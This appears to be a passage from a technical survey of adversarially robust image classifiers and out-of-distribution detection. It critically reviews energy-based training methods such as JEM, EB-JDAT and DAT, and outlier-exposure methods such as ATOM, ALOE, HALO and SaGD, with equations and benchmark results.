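IKL-AT uses the same divergence as EV-AT but without the evidential loss. Compared with plain adversarial training, it raised accuracy under attack by more than four points, but its uncertainty estimates on clean images were worse. A leaderboard of robust accuracies would not show this weakness, though its consequences can be large. With another type of augmentation, TRADES with weight perturbation could answer only 26% of attacked images while keeping its error rate at 5%.

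Weight perturbation, which trains the network to tolerate small changes to its weights, contributes at least as much to EV-AT's gains as the evidential part. Without it, the average of clean and attacked accuracy fell from 71.5% to 68.5%, the same as for TRADES with weight perturbation under that augmentation, and AUGRC was only slightly better than for TRADES. Replacing the evidential loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered accuracy by about two points.

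Removing the alignment term cut average accuracy to 20.1%. Sournac and colleagues conclude that the evidential loss alone isn't robust, but a lack of robustness can't fully explain the drop. A network with normal clean accuracy and no robustness would average over 40%. An average of 20.1% means clean accuracy was at most about 40%, so this version evidently failed to train properly.

AutoAttack is designed to change the predicted label, regardless of whether the system would reject the result. Sournac and colleagues use an attack on the concentrations in training, but their main tests include no equivalent of the confidence-raising attacks on CCAT or the uncertainty attacks on the older Dirichlet models. Those tests also cover only clean, corrupted or attacked inputs from the trained classes, so they don't test whether a network that keeps its evidence steady on a perturbed cat also assigns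 little evidence to a house number.

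## Energy-based training

Every softmax classifier has a counterpart to a prior network's total concentration, but ordinary training does not constrain it. Energy-based training uses this quantity to teach a classifier which images are typical of the training data. Several methods combine energy-based training with adversarial training in a single network.

### A quantity that classification leaves free

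The energy of an image x is

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}$$

In a prior network, the energy is minus the logarithm of the total concentration α₀. Low energy is supposed to indicate a typical image. The table shows two possible outputs for the same photograph of a cat, with cat as the first of three classes.

| Logits | Class probabilities | Cross-entropy loss | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 | 0.025 | −5.02 |
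| (1, −3, −4) | 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 | 0.025 | −1.02 |

Subtracting 4 from every logit raises the energy by 4 but leaves the probabilities and the classification loss unchanged, so that loss does not favour either energy value.

An image paired with a label also has an energy, E(x, y) = −z_y. The cross-entropy loss is the difference between the two energies:

$$-\log p_y = E(x,y) - E(x)$$

### Training a classifier to model images

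Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, gave the free quantity a meaning. In their joint energy-based model, JEM, the probability density of an image is

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

where Z adds up the numerator over every possible image. Training maximises a likelihood with two parts:

$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The first part is ordinary classification. The second is harder because nobody can compute Z, but its gradient with respect to the weights θ doesn't require Z:

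$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial\theta} = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\left[\frac{\partial E(x')}{\partial\theta}\right] - \frac{\partial E(x)}{\partial\theta}$$

Following this gradient lowers the energy of the training image x and raises the energy of images x′ drawn from the model's own distribution. If the model assigns low energy to a meaningless pattern, that pattern will appear among the x′ and training will raise its energy. Once the model's distribution matches the data, the two effects cancel out.

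JEM finds the x′ with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, SGLD, which moves an image towards lower energy and adds a little random noise at each step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \frac{\alpha}{2}\nabla_x E(x_t) + \text{noise}$$

Each weight update uses 20 SGLD steps, which start from pure noise 5% of the time and otherwise from one of 10,000 stored earlier samples. In theory, SGLD needs infinitely many steps and a fixed ratio of noise to step size. Grathwohl and colleagues used far less noise than that ratio requires, so the x′ are only approximate samples. Their printed algorithm adds the second part of the likelihood to the loss with the wrong sign, so following it literally would raise the energy of the training images.

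JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network. Most of that difference comes from removing batch normalisation, which by itself lowered the ordinary network's accuracy to 93.6%.

Training was slow and unstable. One SGLD step takes about as much computation as a whole training step of an ordinary classifier, so using 20 per update makes training roughly 20 times slower. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of "little overhead". The models also regularly diverged. Occasionally an image drawn from the store had unusually high energy, and its gradient was orders of magnitude larger than the others'. Grathwohl and colleagues couldn't solve the problem by clipping the gradients without harming performance, so they restarted from saved checkpoints, lowered the learning rate or doubled the number of SGLD steps. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based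 models and their practical applications* (2023) attributes the instability to poor SGLD samples, which unbalance the contributions of real and generated examples to the gradient.

### Typical images and probable images

Energy was one of JEM's weaker scores for detecting OOD inputs, although a model of p(x) seems well suited to the task. The table gives AUROC in percent for models trained on CIFAR-10.

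| OOD images | Ordinary network, top probability | JEM, energy | JEM, top probability | JEM, energy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 93 | 67 | 89 | 83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85 | 67 | 87 | 82 |
| Celebrity faces | 62 | 75 | 79 | 79 |
| Interpolated CIFAR-10 images | 77 | 65 | 75 | 78 |
| Uniform noise | 97 | 100 | 41 | 100 |

With the top probability as the score, JEM beat the ordinary network on CIFAR-100 and faces but did worse on the other three sets. Grathwohl and colleagues give no figures for the ordinary network's energy, so the experiment doesn't show how much energy-based training improved the energy score.

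One reason for the weak results is that a probable image need not be a typical one. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but it practically never occurs, because sequences with about 60 heads are much more numerous. Glow, another kind of generative model, shows how severe this problem can be with images. Its AUROC on house numbers was 5%, meaning that it nearly always assigned them a higher probability than the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on.

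JEM's energy also seems to depend on more than how familiar an image is. Among the images JEM generated, the 100 with the lowest energy were all automobiles. Within a class, low-energy images had white backgrounds and centred objects, while high-energy ones had colourful backgrounds. A single energy threshold could therefore reject a real frog in a forest but accept an unfamiliar object on a plain background.

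The last column of the table shows an attempt to correct for this. If a probable image is surrounded by improbable ones, the energy changes steeply around it, so Grathwohl and colleagues used the size of the energy's gradient as an anomaly score. This score did much better than energy on most sets but still did worse than the top probability on house numbers and CIFAR-100.

### JEM under attack

Grathwohl and colleagues also found JEM more robust than an ordinary classifier, though less robust than adversarially trained models at many perturbation sizes. They tested an optional defence that runs up to ten sampling steps on an input before classifying it, to move a perturbed image back to a nearby low-energy one. Their PGD attack had access to the gradients through these steps, as an adaptive attack should. Because the attacks took so much computation, they used only 300 images.

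Later tests at the standard perturbation limit of 8/255 found much less robustness. In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) reduced the released JEM model's accuracy to 6.11% with 20 steps of PGD. AutoAttack later reduced it to 4.28%. JEM does better against smaller perturbations, with 40.5% accuracy under AutoAttack when the Euclidean size of the change is at most 0.5.

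### Two loops that change the input

SGLD training and adversarial training both use gradients with respect to the input to make new examples, then update the weights based on those examples. But they change the input for different purposes.

| | JEM's SGLD loop | PGD loop in adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | noise or an earlier sample | a training image |
| Moves towards | lower E(x) | higher E(x, y) − E(x) |
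| Adds noise | at every step | only at the start |
| Limit on the change | none | the budget ε |
| Weight update | raises the energy of the result | raises the probability of the correct label |

SGLD searches for images that the model wrongly rates as typical, while PGD searches near a real image for one that the model misclassifies. Zhu and colleagues tracked E(x, y) and E(x) during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Attacks raised E(x, y), and the weight updates lowered it again. The updates changed E(x) in no consistent direction, as expected, since the classification loss does not constrain it.

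An attack can even make an image look more typical. Suppose PGD changes the logits of the cat photograph from (5, 1, 0) to (2, 8, 0), so the network now predicts "dog". The energy with the correct label, E(x, cat), rises from −5 to −2, but E(x) falls from −5.02 to −8.00. An OOD detector with a threshold on E(x) would accept the attacked image more readily than the clean one, so a low energy is not evidence that an image is unaltered. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Mirza and co-authors that found this pattern in untargeted attacks generally.

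### Adding attacks to the joint model

The simplest combination keeps JEM's model of p(x) and trains the classification part on attacked images x̃:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid \tilde{x}) - \log p(x)$$

Lee, Yang and Oh took this general approach in *Adversarial Training on Joint Energy Based Model for Robust Classification and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020). The survey by Karunanayake and colleagues reports that the method reached 52.36% robust accuracy and an AUROC of 87% on house numbers. The robust accuracy is slightly above what plain adversarial training usually achieves, but the AUROC is lower than the 91.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues got from an ordinary network. The method's two figures may come from different networks, as the survey's paired figures for rotation prediction do.

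*Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (Korst and Asadulaev, 2022) added adversarial training to JEM++, a faster and more stable version of JEM. The main aim was to generate better images.

Joint energy adversarial training, JEAT, which Zhu and colleagues proposed, puts the attacked image into both parts of the likelihood. Its attack raises E(x, y) alone, which just means lowering the correct class's logit. Against an ordinary classifier this worked as well as an attack on the full cross-entropy loss, leaving 0.11% accuracy instead of 0.12%. The weight update then minimises

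$$\underbrace{E(\tilde{x},y)-E(\tilde{x})}_{\text{classification}} + \underbrace{E(\tilde{x})-E(x')}_{\text{image model}} = E(\tilde{x},y)-E(x')$$

where x′ is an SGLD sample. E(x̃) cancels out, so training raises the correct logit on attacked images and raises the energy of generated ones. Clean images enter only as starting points for the attack.

On CIFAR-10, JEAT reached 85.16% accuracy on clean images and 30.55% under 20-step PGD. Its accuracy under attack was much higher than JEM's 6.11%, but well below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for plain adversarial training under a similar attack. JEAT trains against a single-step attack, which may explain part of the shortfall. Zhu and colleagues did not test OOD detection.

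### EB-JDAT

Energy-based joint distribution adversarial training, EB-JDAT, treats the clean image, the attacked image and the label as three parts of one joint distribution. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, factor its likelihood into three terms:

$$\log p(x,\tilde{x},y) = \log p(y \mid \tilde{x},x) + \log p(\tilde{x}\mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The first term is robust classification. Training raises the probability of the correct label with cross-entropy, as in adversarial training.

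The second term makes attacked images as typical as clean ones. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|\le\varepsilon}\big(E(\tilde{x}\mid x)-E(x)\big)\right]$$

The inner loop searches for a perturbed image with high energy, and the weight update lowers that energy towards the clean image's. Jiang and colleagues use five steps within a perturbation budget of 8/255. E(x̃ | x) is presumably the energy of the attacked image, since the classifier takes one image at a time. However, the algorithm's steps increase E(x, y), the energy that includes the label. As the cat example shows, E(x, y) can rise while E(x) falls, so the search may not find the image the objective describes.

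The third term is JEM's model of clean images, with SGLD samples as before. Its printed gradient has the opposite sign from the likelihood gradient, while the second term's gradient has the right sign. Anyone reimplementing the method would have to correct the third term's sign before adding the terms.

Jiang and colleagues built EB-JDAT on JEM++ and SADAJEM, two descendants of JEM that are more stable than the original. The table gives the best results in percent, all at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The last column gives the most robust competing method trained without extra generated images.

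| Dataset | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Best competitor, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.39 | 66.30 | 55.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.35 | 35.63 | 30.93 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes at 64 by 64 pixels | 63.02 | 32.40 | 24.52 |

The introduction gives a higher AutoAttack figure for CIFAR-10, 68.76%, but the results table lists that number under PGD.

The energy terms account for little of the method's lead of nearly eleven points on CIFAR-10. In an ablation with JEM++, the full method scored 64.61% under AutoAttack. With only the classification term, it still scored 62.96%, seven points above the best competitor. Jiang and colleagues call that version standard adversarial training, but it scored far higher than any of the adversarially trained baselines, so something else in the training setup or the evaluation must explain most of the lead. The energy terms did prevent a training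 collapse, which occurred at epoch 41 without them, and they made the network's generated images much more realistic.

Some of the attack results also need an independent check. Of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the two PGD variants reduced accuracy to about 65%, but FAB left it at 90.52%, no lower than on clean images, so FAB evidently failed on this network. Jiang and colleagues checked for gradient masking, and some of the results are reassuring. Robust accuracy fell to 2.29% when they quadrupled the budget, and multi-step attacks were stronger than single-step attacks.

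Results under transfer attacks, which use images crafted against another network, are harder to interpret. EB-JDAT's accuracy under these attacks was 39.06%, far below its accuracy under direct attack. Transfer attacks that succeed more often than direct ones are a classic sign of gradient masking, but TRADES shows the same pattern, with 22.57% accuracy under transfer attacks and 56.10% under direct PGD. The attack budget for the transfer test isn't stated, and a larger budget than in the direct attacks would explain both results.

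Jiang and colleagues report no OOD detection results for any of these networks. They compare the energies of clean, attacked and generated images, but not of photographs from unknown classes. EB-JDAT's energy could serve as an OOD score, and its second term should help keep a perturbed image of a cat from being mistaken for OOD. It is unknown whether an image of a house number would get a higher energy than both the clean and perturbed cat images, and JEM's AUROC of 67% gives reason for doubt.

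Training on CIFAR-10 took 32 hours on one graphics card with JEM++ and 67 hours with SADAJEM. Jiang and colleagues estimate that methods that add a million generated images would take about 1,438 hours. They used a reduced version of ImageNet to limit computation, and they call training on complex, high-resolution images an unsolved problem.

### Replacing the sampler with PGD

Yin and colleagues remove SGLD altogether. Their method, dual adversarial training (DAT), builds on a 2022 energy model by Yin, Li and Rohde that learned to distinguish real images from perturbed unrelated ones. They first released the DAT paper in October 2025 under the title *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*.

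DAT uses PGD for two purposes. One loop attacks training images in the usual way. The other starts from an unrelated photograph, picks a class at random and lowers the energy for that class, with no limit on the total change:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\frac{\nabla_x E(x_t,y')}{\|\nabla_x E(x_t,y')\|_2}$$

Here η is the step size and y′ the chosen class. If y′ is "cat", the photograph gradually acquires features of a cat. Training then treats the result x_T as a fake that the energy must separate from real images:

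$$L = -\log p(y\mid\tilde{x}) - \log\sigma(-E(x)) - \log\big(1-\sigma(-E(x_T))\big)$$

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so σ(−E) acts as the probability that an image is real.

This form makes training more stable. In JEM, the loss pushes down the energy of a real image equally hard however low it already is. DAT scales this push by 1 − σ(−E(x)), which is 0.5 at an energy of 0 but only 0.007 at −5, so an image that the network already recognises as real has almost no further effect. Adversarial training of the classifier also keeps the energy's gradients from exploding. Yin and colleagues report that no run diverged.

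The drawback is that E(x) no longer estimates a density, because in the ideal solution every real image has an energy of exactly 0, whether it is common or rare. This also fixes the free constant from the start of the section. The logits (5, 1, 0) would become about (−0.02, −4.02, −5.02), the logarithms of the class probabilities.

Losing the density might not matter for OOD detection, because a detector only needs to determine whether an image could have come from the training distribution. But the ideal solution guarantees only that other images have an energy of at least 0, so an unfamiliar image could also score exactly 0.

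Yin and colleagues measured robustness with AutoAttack, limiting the Euclidean norm of perturbations to 0.5 for CIFAR and 3.0 for ImageNet, so the figures below are not comparable with EB-JDAT's. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in percent.

| Dataset and network | Adversarial training alone | DAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 92.43 / 75.73 | 91.92 / 75.75 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 72.16 / 47.78 | 65.76 / 45.94 |
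| ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, ResNet-50 | 64.91 / 39.96 | 61.31 / 39.96 |

The energy term adds no meaningful robustness and lowers clean accuracy, by more than six points on CIFAR-100. Its main benefit is better image generation. More steps in the second loop improve the generated images further but reduce both clean and robust accuracy.

DAT requires much less computation than its predecessors because most of its training is ordinary adversarial training. It adds the energy term only in a short second stage, and total computation is 1.05 to 1.56 times that of adversarial training alone. If a robust network already exists, the first stage is unnecessary. On ImageNet, the second stage for the ResNet-50 took 2.4 hours on four accelerators.

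Unlike Jiang and colleagues, Yin and colleagues tested OOD detection. DAT generally did worse than RATIO, which trains a classifier to have low confidence on unrelated images even when an attacker perturbs them. The gap remained when they used the same strong image alterations in both parts of DAT's loss, so they attribute it to the methods' different objectives. RATIO directly lowers confidence on unfamiliar images, while DAT shapes its energy mainly to generate convincing images.

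## Adversarial training on outliers

RATIO, which detected unfamiliar images better than DAT did, is one of a family of methods that train on such images. Each method needs a second set of images, called outliers, that belong to none of the trained classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, these could be photographs of furniture, flowers and beaches. An attacker can perturb an outlier as easily as a familiar image, so most of these methods also attack the outliers during training.

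### Worst-case losses on two sets of images

The simplest version is outlier exposure, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich. It trains the classifier as usual on labelled images and adds a term that pulls the output on outliers towards the uniform distribution. It perturbs neither set. Perturbing both gives the general objective:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i(x'+\delta)\right]$$

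Here x is a labelled image, x′ is an outlier and λ sets how much the outliers count. The first part is ordinary adversarial training. The second looks for the perturbation that takes the output on an outlier furthest from uniform. (Prior networks also train on outliers, but with a flat Dirichlet distribution as the target.)

With ten classes, the expression inside the second part has a minimum of 2.30, reached when the output is uniform. It equals 4.15 if one class gets 91% and the other nine get 1% each. Suppose a network gives a uniform output for a photograph of a sofa, but a slight perturbation makes it classify the photograph as a truck with 91% confidence. Outlier exposure computes 2.30 on the clean photograph, which can't be reduced further. The adversarial version finds the perturbed photograph, computes 4.15 and adjusts the weights to lower it.

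### Four early methods

ACET, which Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proposed alongside their explanation of overconfidence in ReLU networks, perturbs only the outliers. Because the labelled images stay clean, nothing in the loss stops an attacker from making an image of a cat look out-of-distribution. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, report that ACET's FPR95, averaged over several attacks, exceeded 60% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on CIFAR-100.

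*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) also leaves the labelled images clean. It replaces the uniform target with an extra class for "none of these", so a ten-class network has eleven outputs, and the eleventh serves as the OOD score. ATOM perturbs some of the outliers and selects those that are hard for the current network to reject. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, its false positive rate was 53.9% lower than ACET's.

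ALOE and RATIO use the full general objective. ALOE limits the change to each pixel value, while RATIO limits the Euclidean size of the whole perturbation.

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) compares several methods, each using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The outliers came from TIN597, a set of small photographs. The attacks ran 40 steps of PGD at 8/255 against each detector's own output, to make familiar images look unfamiliar, unfamiliar images look familiar, or both. Attacking both is the hardest setting because the two sets of scores move towards each other, which effectively doubles the attack budget. The table gives AUROC in percent, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar images.

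| Training | No attack | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 90.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 91.4 | 3.3 | 49.8 | 0.1 |
| ALOE | 73.8 | 50.8 | 53.7 | 31.9 |
| TRADES, no outliers | 71.7 | 57.3 | 58.6 | 44.5 |

Outlier exposure works well on clean images, but attacks almost completely reverse the ranking of methods. ATOM resists attacks on OOD images to some extent but has almost no defence against attacks on in-distribution images. ALOE defends against both kinds of attack but scores about 17 points lower on clean images. TRADES, which trains on no outliers, withstood every attack better than ALOE, so the form of the adversarial loss evidently matters as well as the choice of images to perturb.

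### HALO's five loss terms

HALO builds on TRADES, whose theory separates a classifier's errors under attack into images already on the wrong side of the decision boundary and images on the right side but close enough for a perturbation to push them across. Lyons Keenan and colleagues apply the same split to the OOD detector, which is also a two-way classifier. It labels an input OOD if the entropy of the class probabilities exceeds a threshold. Training should therefore raise the entropy on outliers and keep it steady under perturbation.

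The loss on a labelled image has three terms, and the loss on an outlier has two:

$$\ell_{\text{ID}} = -\log p_y(x) + \beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big[p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big] - \gamma\log p_{\tilde y}(x+2\delta)$$

$$\ell_{\text{OE}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[p(x')\,\|\,U\big] + \beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big[p(x')\,\|\,p(x'+\delta)\big]$$

The full loss is the average of the first plus η times the average of the second. In the main experiments, η is 2, β is 3 and γ is 0.5.

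The terms with weight β apply the TRADES penalty to both sets of images. If an attack hardly changes the probabilities, it can't change the label or the entropy much, so the same kind of term protects both the classifier and the detector.

HALO takes the divergence from uniform in the opposite direction to outlier exposure's usual loss. This divergence equals log K minus the entropy. With ten classes, it is 0 for a uniform output, 1.80 for the output with 91% on one class, and at most 2.30. The term in the general objective has no upper limit, so an extremely confident mistake on an outlier counts for less in HALO than in ALOE.

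The remaining term, with weight γ, comes from an earlier method, helper-based adversarial training. Adversarial training tends to push decision boundaries further from the data than the budget requires, which lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The helper term doubles the perturbation δ and trains the network to give x + 2δ the label ỹ that an undefended network gives to x + δ. If the undefended network mistakes a perturbed image of a cat for a dog, HALO learns to answer "cat" within the budget but "dog" at x + 2δ.

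A calculation suggests that the training attack on familiar images would not make them look unfamiliar to the detector, contrary to what Lyons Keenan and colleagues expect. Suppose the network gives 91% to "cat" and 1% to each other class. A perturbation that makes the output uniform produces a divergence of 1.80, while one that moves the 91% to "dog" produces 4.06. PGD would therefore push the output towards a confident "dog", which the detector would accept as familiar. The term still helps against both attacks, because keeping the largest divergence small keeps the others small too.

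To test whether training needs attacks on both sets of images, they trained a small network on points in a plane, with two squares for the classes and two for the outliers. When they attacked only the class points during training, the network classified perturbed class points correctly but still mistook perturbed outliers for familiar points. When they attacked only the outliers, it recognised perturbed outliers but made errors on perturbed class points. Only the network trained with attacks on both handled every permitted perturbation correctly. The two kinds of robustness are less separate with photographs, since TRADES kept an AUROC of 58.6% under attacks on OOD images without training on any outliers.

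### Accuracy and detection on the same weights

The table below gives HALO's results on CIFAR-10 with some terms removed or added. All results are percentages averaged over three runs. AutoAttack tests the classifier, and 40-step PGD tests the detector. AUROC is the mean over six OOD sets. The settings for all but the last row were chosen to give similar accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, ID attacked | AUROC, OOD attacked | AUROC, both attacked |
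|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 80.6 | 48.0 | 71.9 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 46.3 |
| TRADES with helper | 83.6 | 47.6 | 76.3 | 58.2 | 62.6 | 43.7 |
| HALO without helper | 83.4 | 47.1 | 90.2 | 75.7 | 77.9 | 58.8 |
| HALO | 84.2 | 47.6 | 92.0 | 77.6 | 80.2 | 60.4 |
| HALO, helper on outliers too | 83.9 | 42.8 | 90.9 | 70.5 | 76.4 | 51.1 |

The second and fourth rows use the same β and γ, so they differ only in the outlier terms. Adding those terms raised AUROC by about 16 points on clean images and 17 under the double attack, without lowering either accuracy. This is strong evidence that one training objective can serve both purposes, because the labels and the OOD scores come from the same weights. HALO also goes beyond unified robustness as Karunanayake and colleagues define it, because it is designed to reject perturbed OOD images as well as clean ones. But it requires a separate training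 run for the ordinary network that supplies the helper labels.

HALO performs worse on near-OOD images than its averages suggest. Against CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 83.4% on clean images, 66.9% with ID images attacked, 67.5% with OOD images attacked and 48.9% with both attacked, which is slightly worse than guessing. The clean figure is also about seven points below that of outlier exposure, so robustness still comes with weaker detection on clean images.

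The attacks look reasonably strong. HALO's mean AUROC under the double attack fell only from 63.1% with 5 PGD steps to 61.8% with 120. Square Attack and attacks transferred from another network did less damage than PGD, so there is no obvious sign of gradient masking. However, the attack moves the output towards or away from uniform, while the main tests use a generalised entropy as the detection score. This objective is closely related to the score, but attacking the exact score could do slightly more damage.

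Lyons Keenan and colleagues also describe HALO as tuneable, since β can take different values for ID images and outliers, but the effect is tiny. Settings chosen for attacks on ID images scored 0.4 points higher than settings chosen for attacks on OOD images when ID images were attacked, and 0.3 points lower when OOD images were attacked.

HALO performs much worse on harder datasets. When trained on CIFAR-100, it reached 60.5% clean accuracy and 22.8% under AutoAttack. Mean AUROC was 77.2% without an attack, 52.0% under either single attack and 30.1% under both. No tested method exceeded 50% under both. To test whether the number of classes was the cause, Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained on only the first 25 classes, but AUROC against CIFAR-10 under both attacks rose only from 24.1% to 30.7%. A network trained on German traffic signs reached an AUROC of 94.3% under both attacks, but the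 unfamiliar images were textures, which look nothing like traffic signs.

### A defence that avoids outliers

Li and colleagues object that outlier exposure depends on large auxiliary datasets, and that nobody knows which outliers to include. Their sharpness-aware geometric defence, SaGD, trains only on perturbed in-distribution images. This training is meant to pack each class into a compact region of feature space, so that out-of-distribution images fall outside those regions.

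The network produces two sets of features. One lies on a sphere, where each class k has a central direction μ_k, its prototype. Two losses shape this set:

$$L_{\text{com}} = -\log\frac{e^{\mu_y\cdot z/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\mu_j\cdot z/\tau}}, \qquad L_{\text{dis}} = \frac1K\sum_{i}\log\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}e^{\mu_i\cdot\mu_j/\tau}$$

The first pulls an image's features z towards its own prototype, and the second pushes the prototypes apart. Li and colleagues describe the second this way but print it with a minus sign, which would pull the prototypes together.

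The other set of features lies in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the available room grows rapidly with distance from the centre. This suits hierarchies such as animals, dogs and breeds of dog. Its loss is contrastive, with D as the distance through the curved space and P(i) as the images that share a class with image i:

$$L_{\text{hyp}} = -\sum_i\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{-D(z_i,z_p)/\tau}}{\sum_a e^{-D(z_i,z_a)/\tau}}$$

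The sum over a covers the other images in the comparison. The full loss adds ordinary cross-entropy:

$$L = L_{\text{com}} + L_{\text{dis}} + L_{\text{hyp}} + L_{\text{CE}}$$

The training attack, Jitter, divides the logits by the largest absolute logit and multiplies them by 10 before applying the softmax. As with AutoAttack's ratio loss, the scale of the logits then has no effect. Jitter adds random noise to the rescaled probabilities and moves them as far as possible from the correct label. Once an attack succeeds, Jitter searches for a smaller perturbation that still works.

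The "sharpness-aware" part perturbs the weights during training, as DAQ-SDP and EV-AT do. The aim is to flatten the loss, which adversarial training can make rugged. Before each update, SaGD takes a step of size ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

$$\theta^{*} = \theta + \rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta)}{\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|}$$

It then uses the gradient at θ* to update the weights. (SaGD uses a version of this step adapted to curved spaces.)

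At test time, the OOD score is the distance from an image's features to those of the k-th nearest training image. The table shows FPR95 followed by AUROC for CIFAR-10, both in percent and averaged over six OOD sets. The last column averages results over the clean condition and five attacks at 8/255. ATD uses generated outliers.

| Training | No attack | PGD | FGSM | Average of six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
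| ATOM | 23.6 / 88.2 | 66.1 / 72.6 | 55.1 / 80.4 | 56.1 / 79.1 |
| ATD | 27.5 / 94.2 | 57.0 / 79.6 | 37.6 / 90.7 | 42.6 / 87.4 |
| SaGD without attacks or flattening | 21.6 / 96.1 | 82.5 / 72.0 | 78.3 / 78.0 | 69.1 / 79.5 |
| SaGD without flattening | 30.3 / 94.9 | 30.9 / 94.7 | 38.1 / 93.3 | 32.4 / 94.5 |
| SaGD | 22.5 / 95.8 | 28.7 / 94.7 | 37.2 / 93.0 | 27.7 / 94.8 |

Training against Jitter accounts for nearly all of the robustness. Flattening the loss lowers FPR95 by almost five points but barely changes AUROC. When PGD replaced Jitter as the training attack, AUROC on clean images dropped to 60.3%, though it was 95.2% under FGSM. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to one kind of perturbation.

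These figures look much better than HALO's, but the tests are probably much easier. Li and colleagues took their attacks from a standard toolbox of attacks on classifiers, and they describe no attack on the nearest-neighbour distance that SaGD uses as its score. Their "adaptive attacks" include AutoAttack, under which AUROC was 93.0%, but "adaptive" here refers only to PGD's step size.

Two of their results suggest that the attacks did not target the detector effectively. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, SaGD's AUROC was higher under PGD than on clean images (88.1% against 87.3%), and ATD's scores under FAB were identical to its clean scores. Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 79.6% for ATD under PGD, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues found a mean of only 59.1% when they attacked its score directly on both sets, even though they tested a version with extra training data. Three of the six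 OOD sets differ between the papers, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points.

Li and colleagues don't report classification accuracy on either clean or attacked inputs, so their experiments don't show whether SaGD still classifies a perturbed image of a cat correctly.

### Collected, generated and synthetic outliers

Most of the methods above take outliers from an existing set of images, which is simple but makes the detector depend on what that set contains. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues instead train a generator to make artificial outliers. Their method, the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD), also uses a robust classifier, trained beforehand, to turn images into features, and a discriminator to judge whether features come from a familiar image.

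The generator is trained to fool the discriminator, so its outputs already act as adversarial examples, and only the in-distribution images need PGD. However, once a few kinds of outlier fool the discriminator, training does not push the generator to produce others. ATD therefore also trains on real outliers, which it weights separately.

ATD's results depend heavily on the classifier that supplies its features. The original version used one trained on half a million extra images with automatically assigned labels. In tests by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, ATD's AUROC against CIFAR-100 under both attacks was 35.0% without those images and 44.7% with them and longer training. The same change raised HALO's AUROC only from 48.9% to 49.4%. ATD clearly beat HALO on handwritten digits, with 95.5% under both attacks against 77.1%, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD's unstable training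 had overfitted to such simple images.

RODEO (2024), by Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, adds to the outliers with the help of a pre-trained model that links images and text. Text gives some control over how close an outlier is to the training classes. For a network trained to recognise trucks, a tractor would be a closer outlier than a waterfall.

AROS, the method in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024), synthesises outliers as feature vectors rather than images, so it needs no second dataset. But a synthetic feature vector may not match any possible photograph, and it has no pixels for PGD to perturb. For robustness, AROS relies on Lyapunov stability, the property of a system that returns to its resting point after a small push. It aims to make the features of a perturbed image settle where those of the clean image would.

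*Out of Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (2025) adversarially perturbs synthetic outliers to lower their energy-based scores, which makes them look more familiar, and trains the network to reject them. The paper reports that this improves robustness on OOD images and detection of unperturbed OOD images, with no loss of classification accuracy.

### Outliers that are too easy or too close

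A network learns very little from an outlier it already rejects. The experiments in *ATOM* support this. ATOM ranks outliers by the current network's OOD score, and a setting, q, determines how far up the ranking selection starts. At q = 0.75, the selected outliers were too easy, and detection got worse on all three training datasets. Detectors trained on randomly chosen outliers were also generally less robust than those trained on hard ones.

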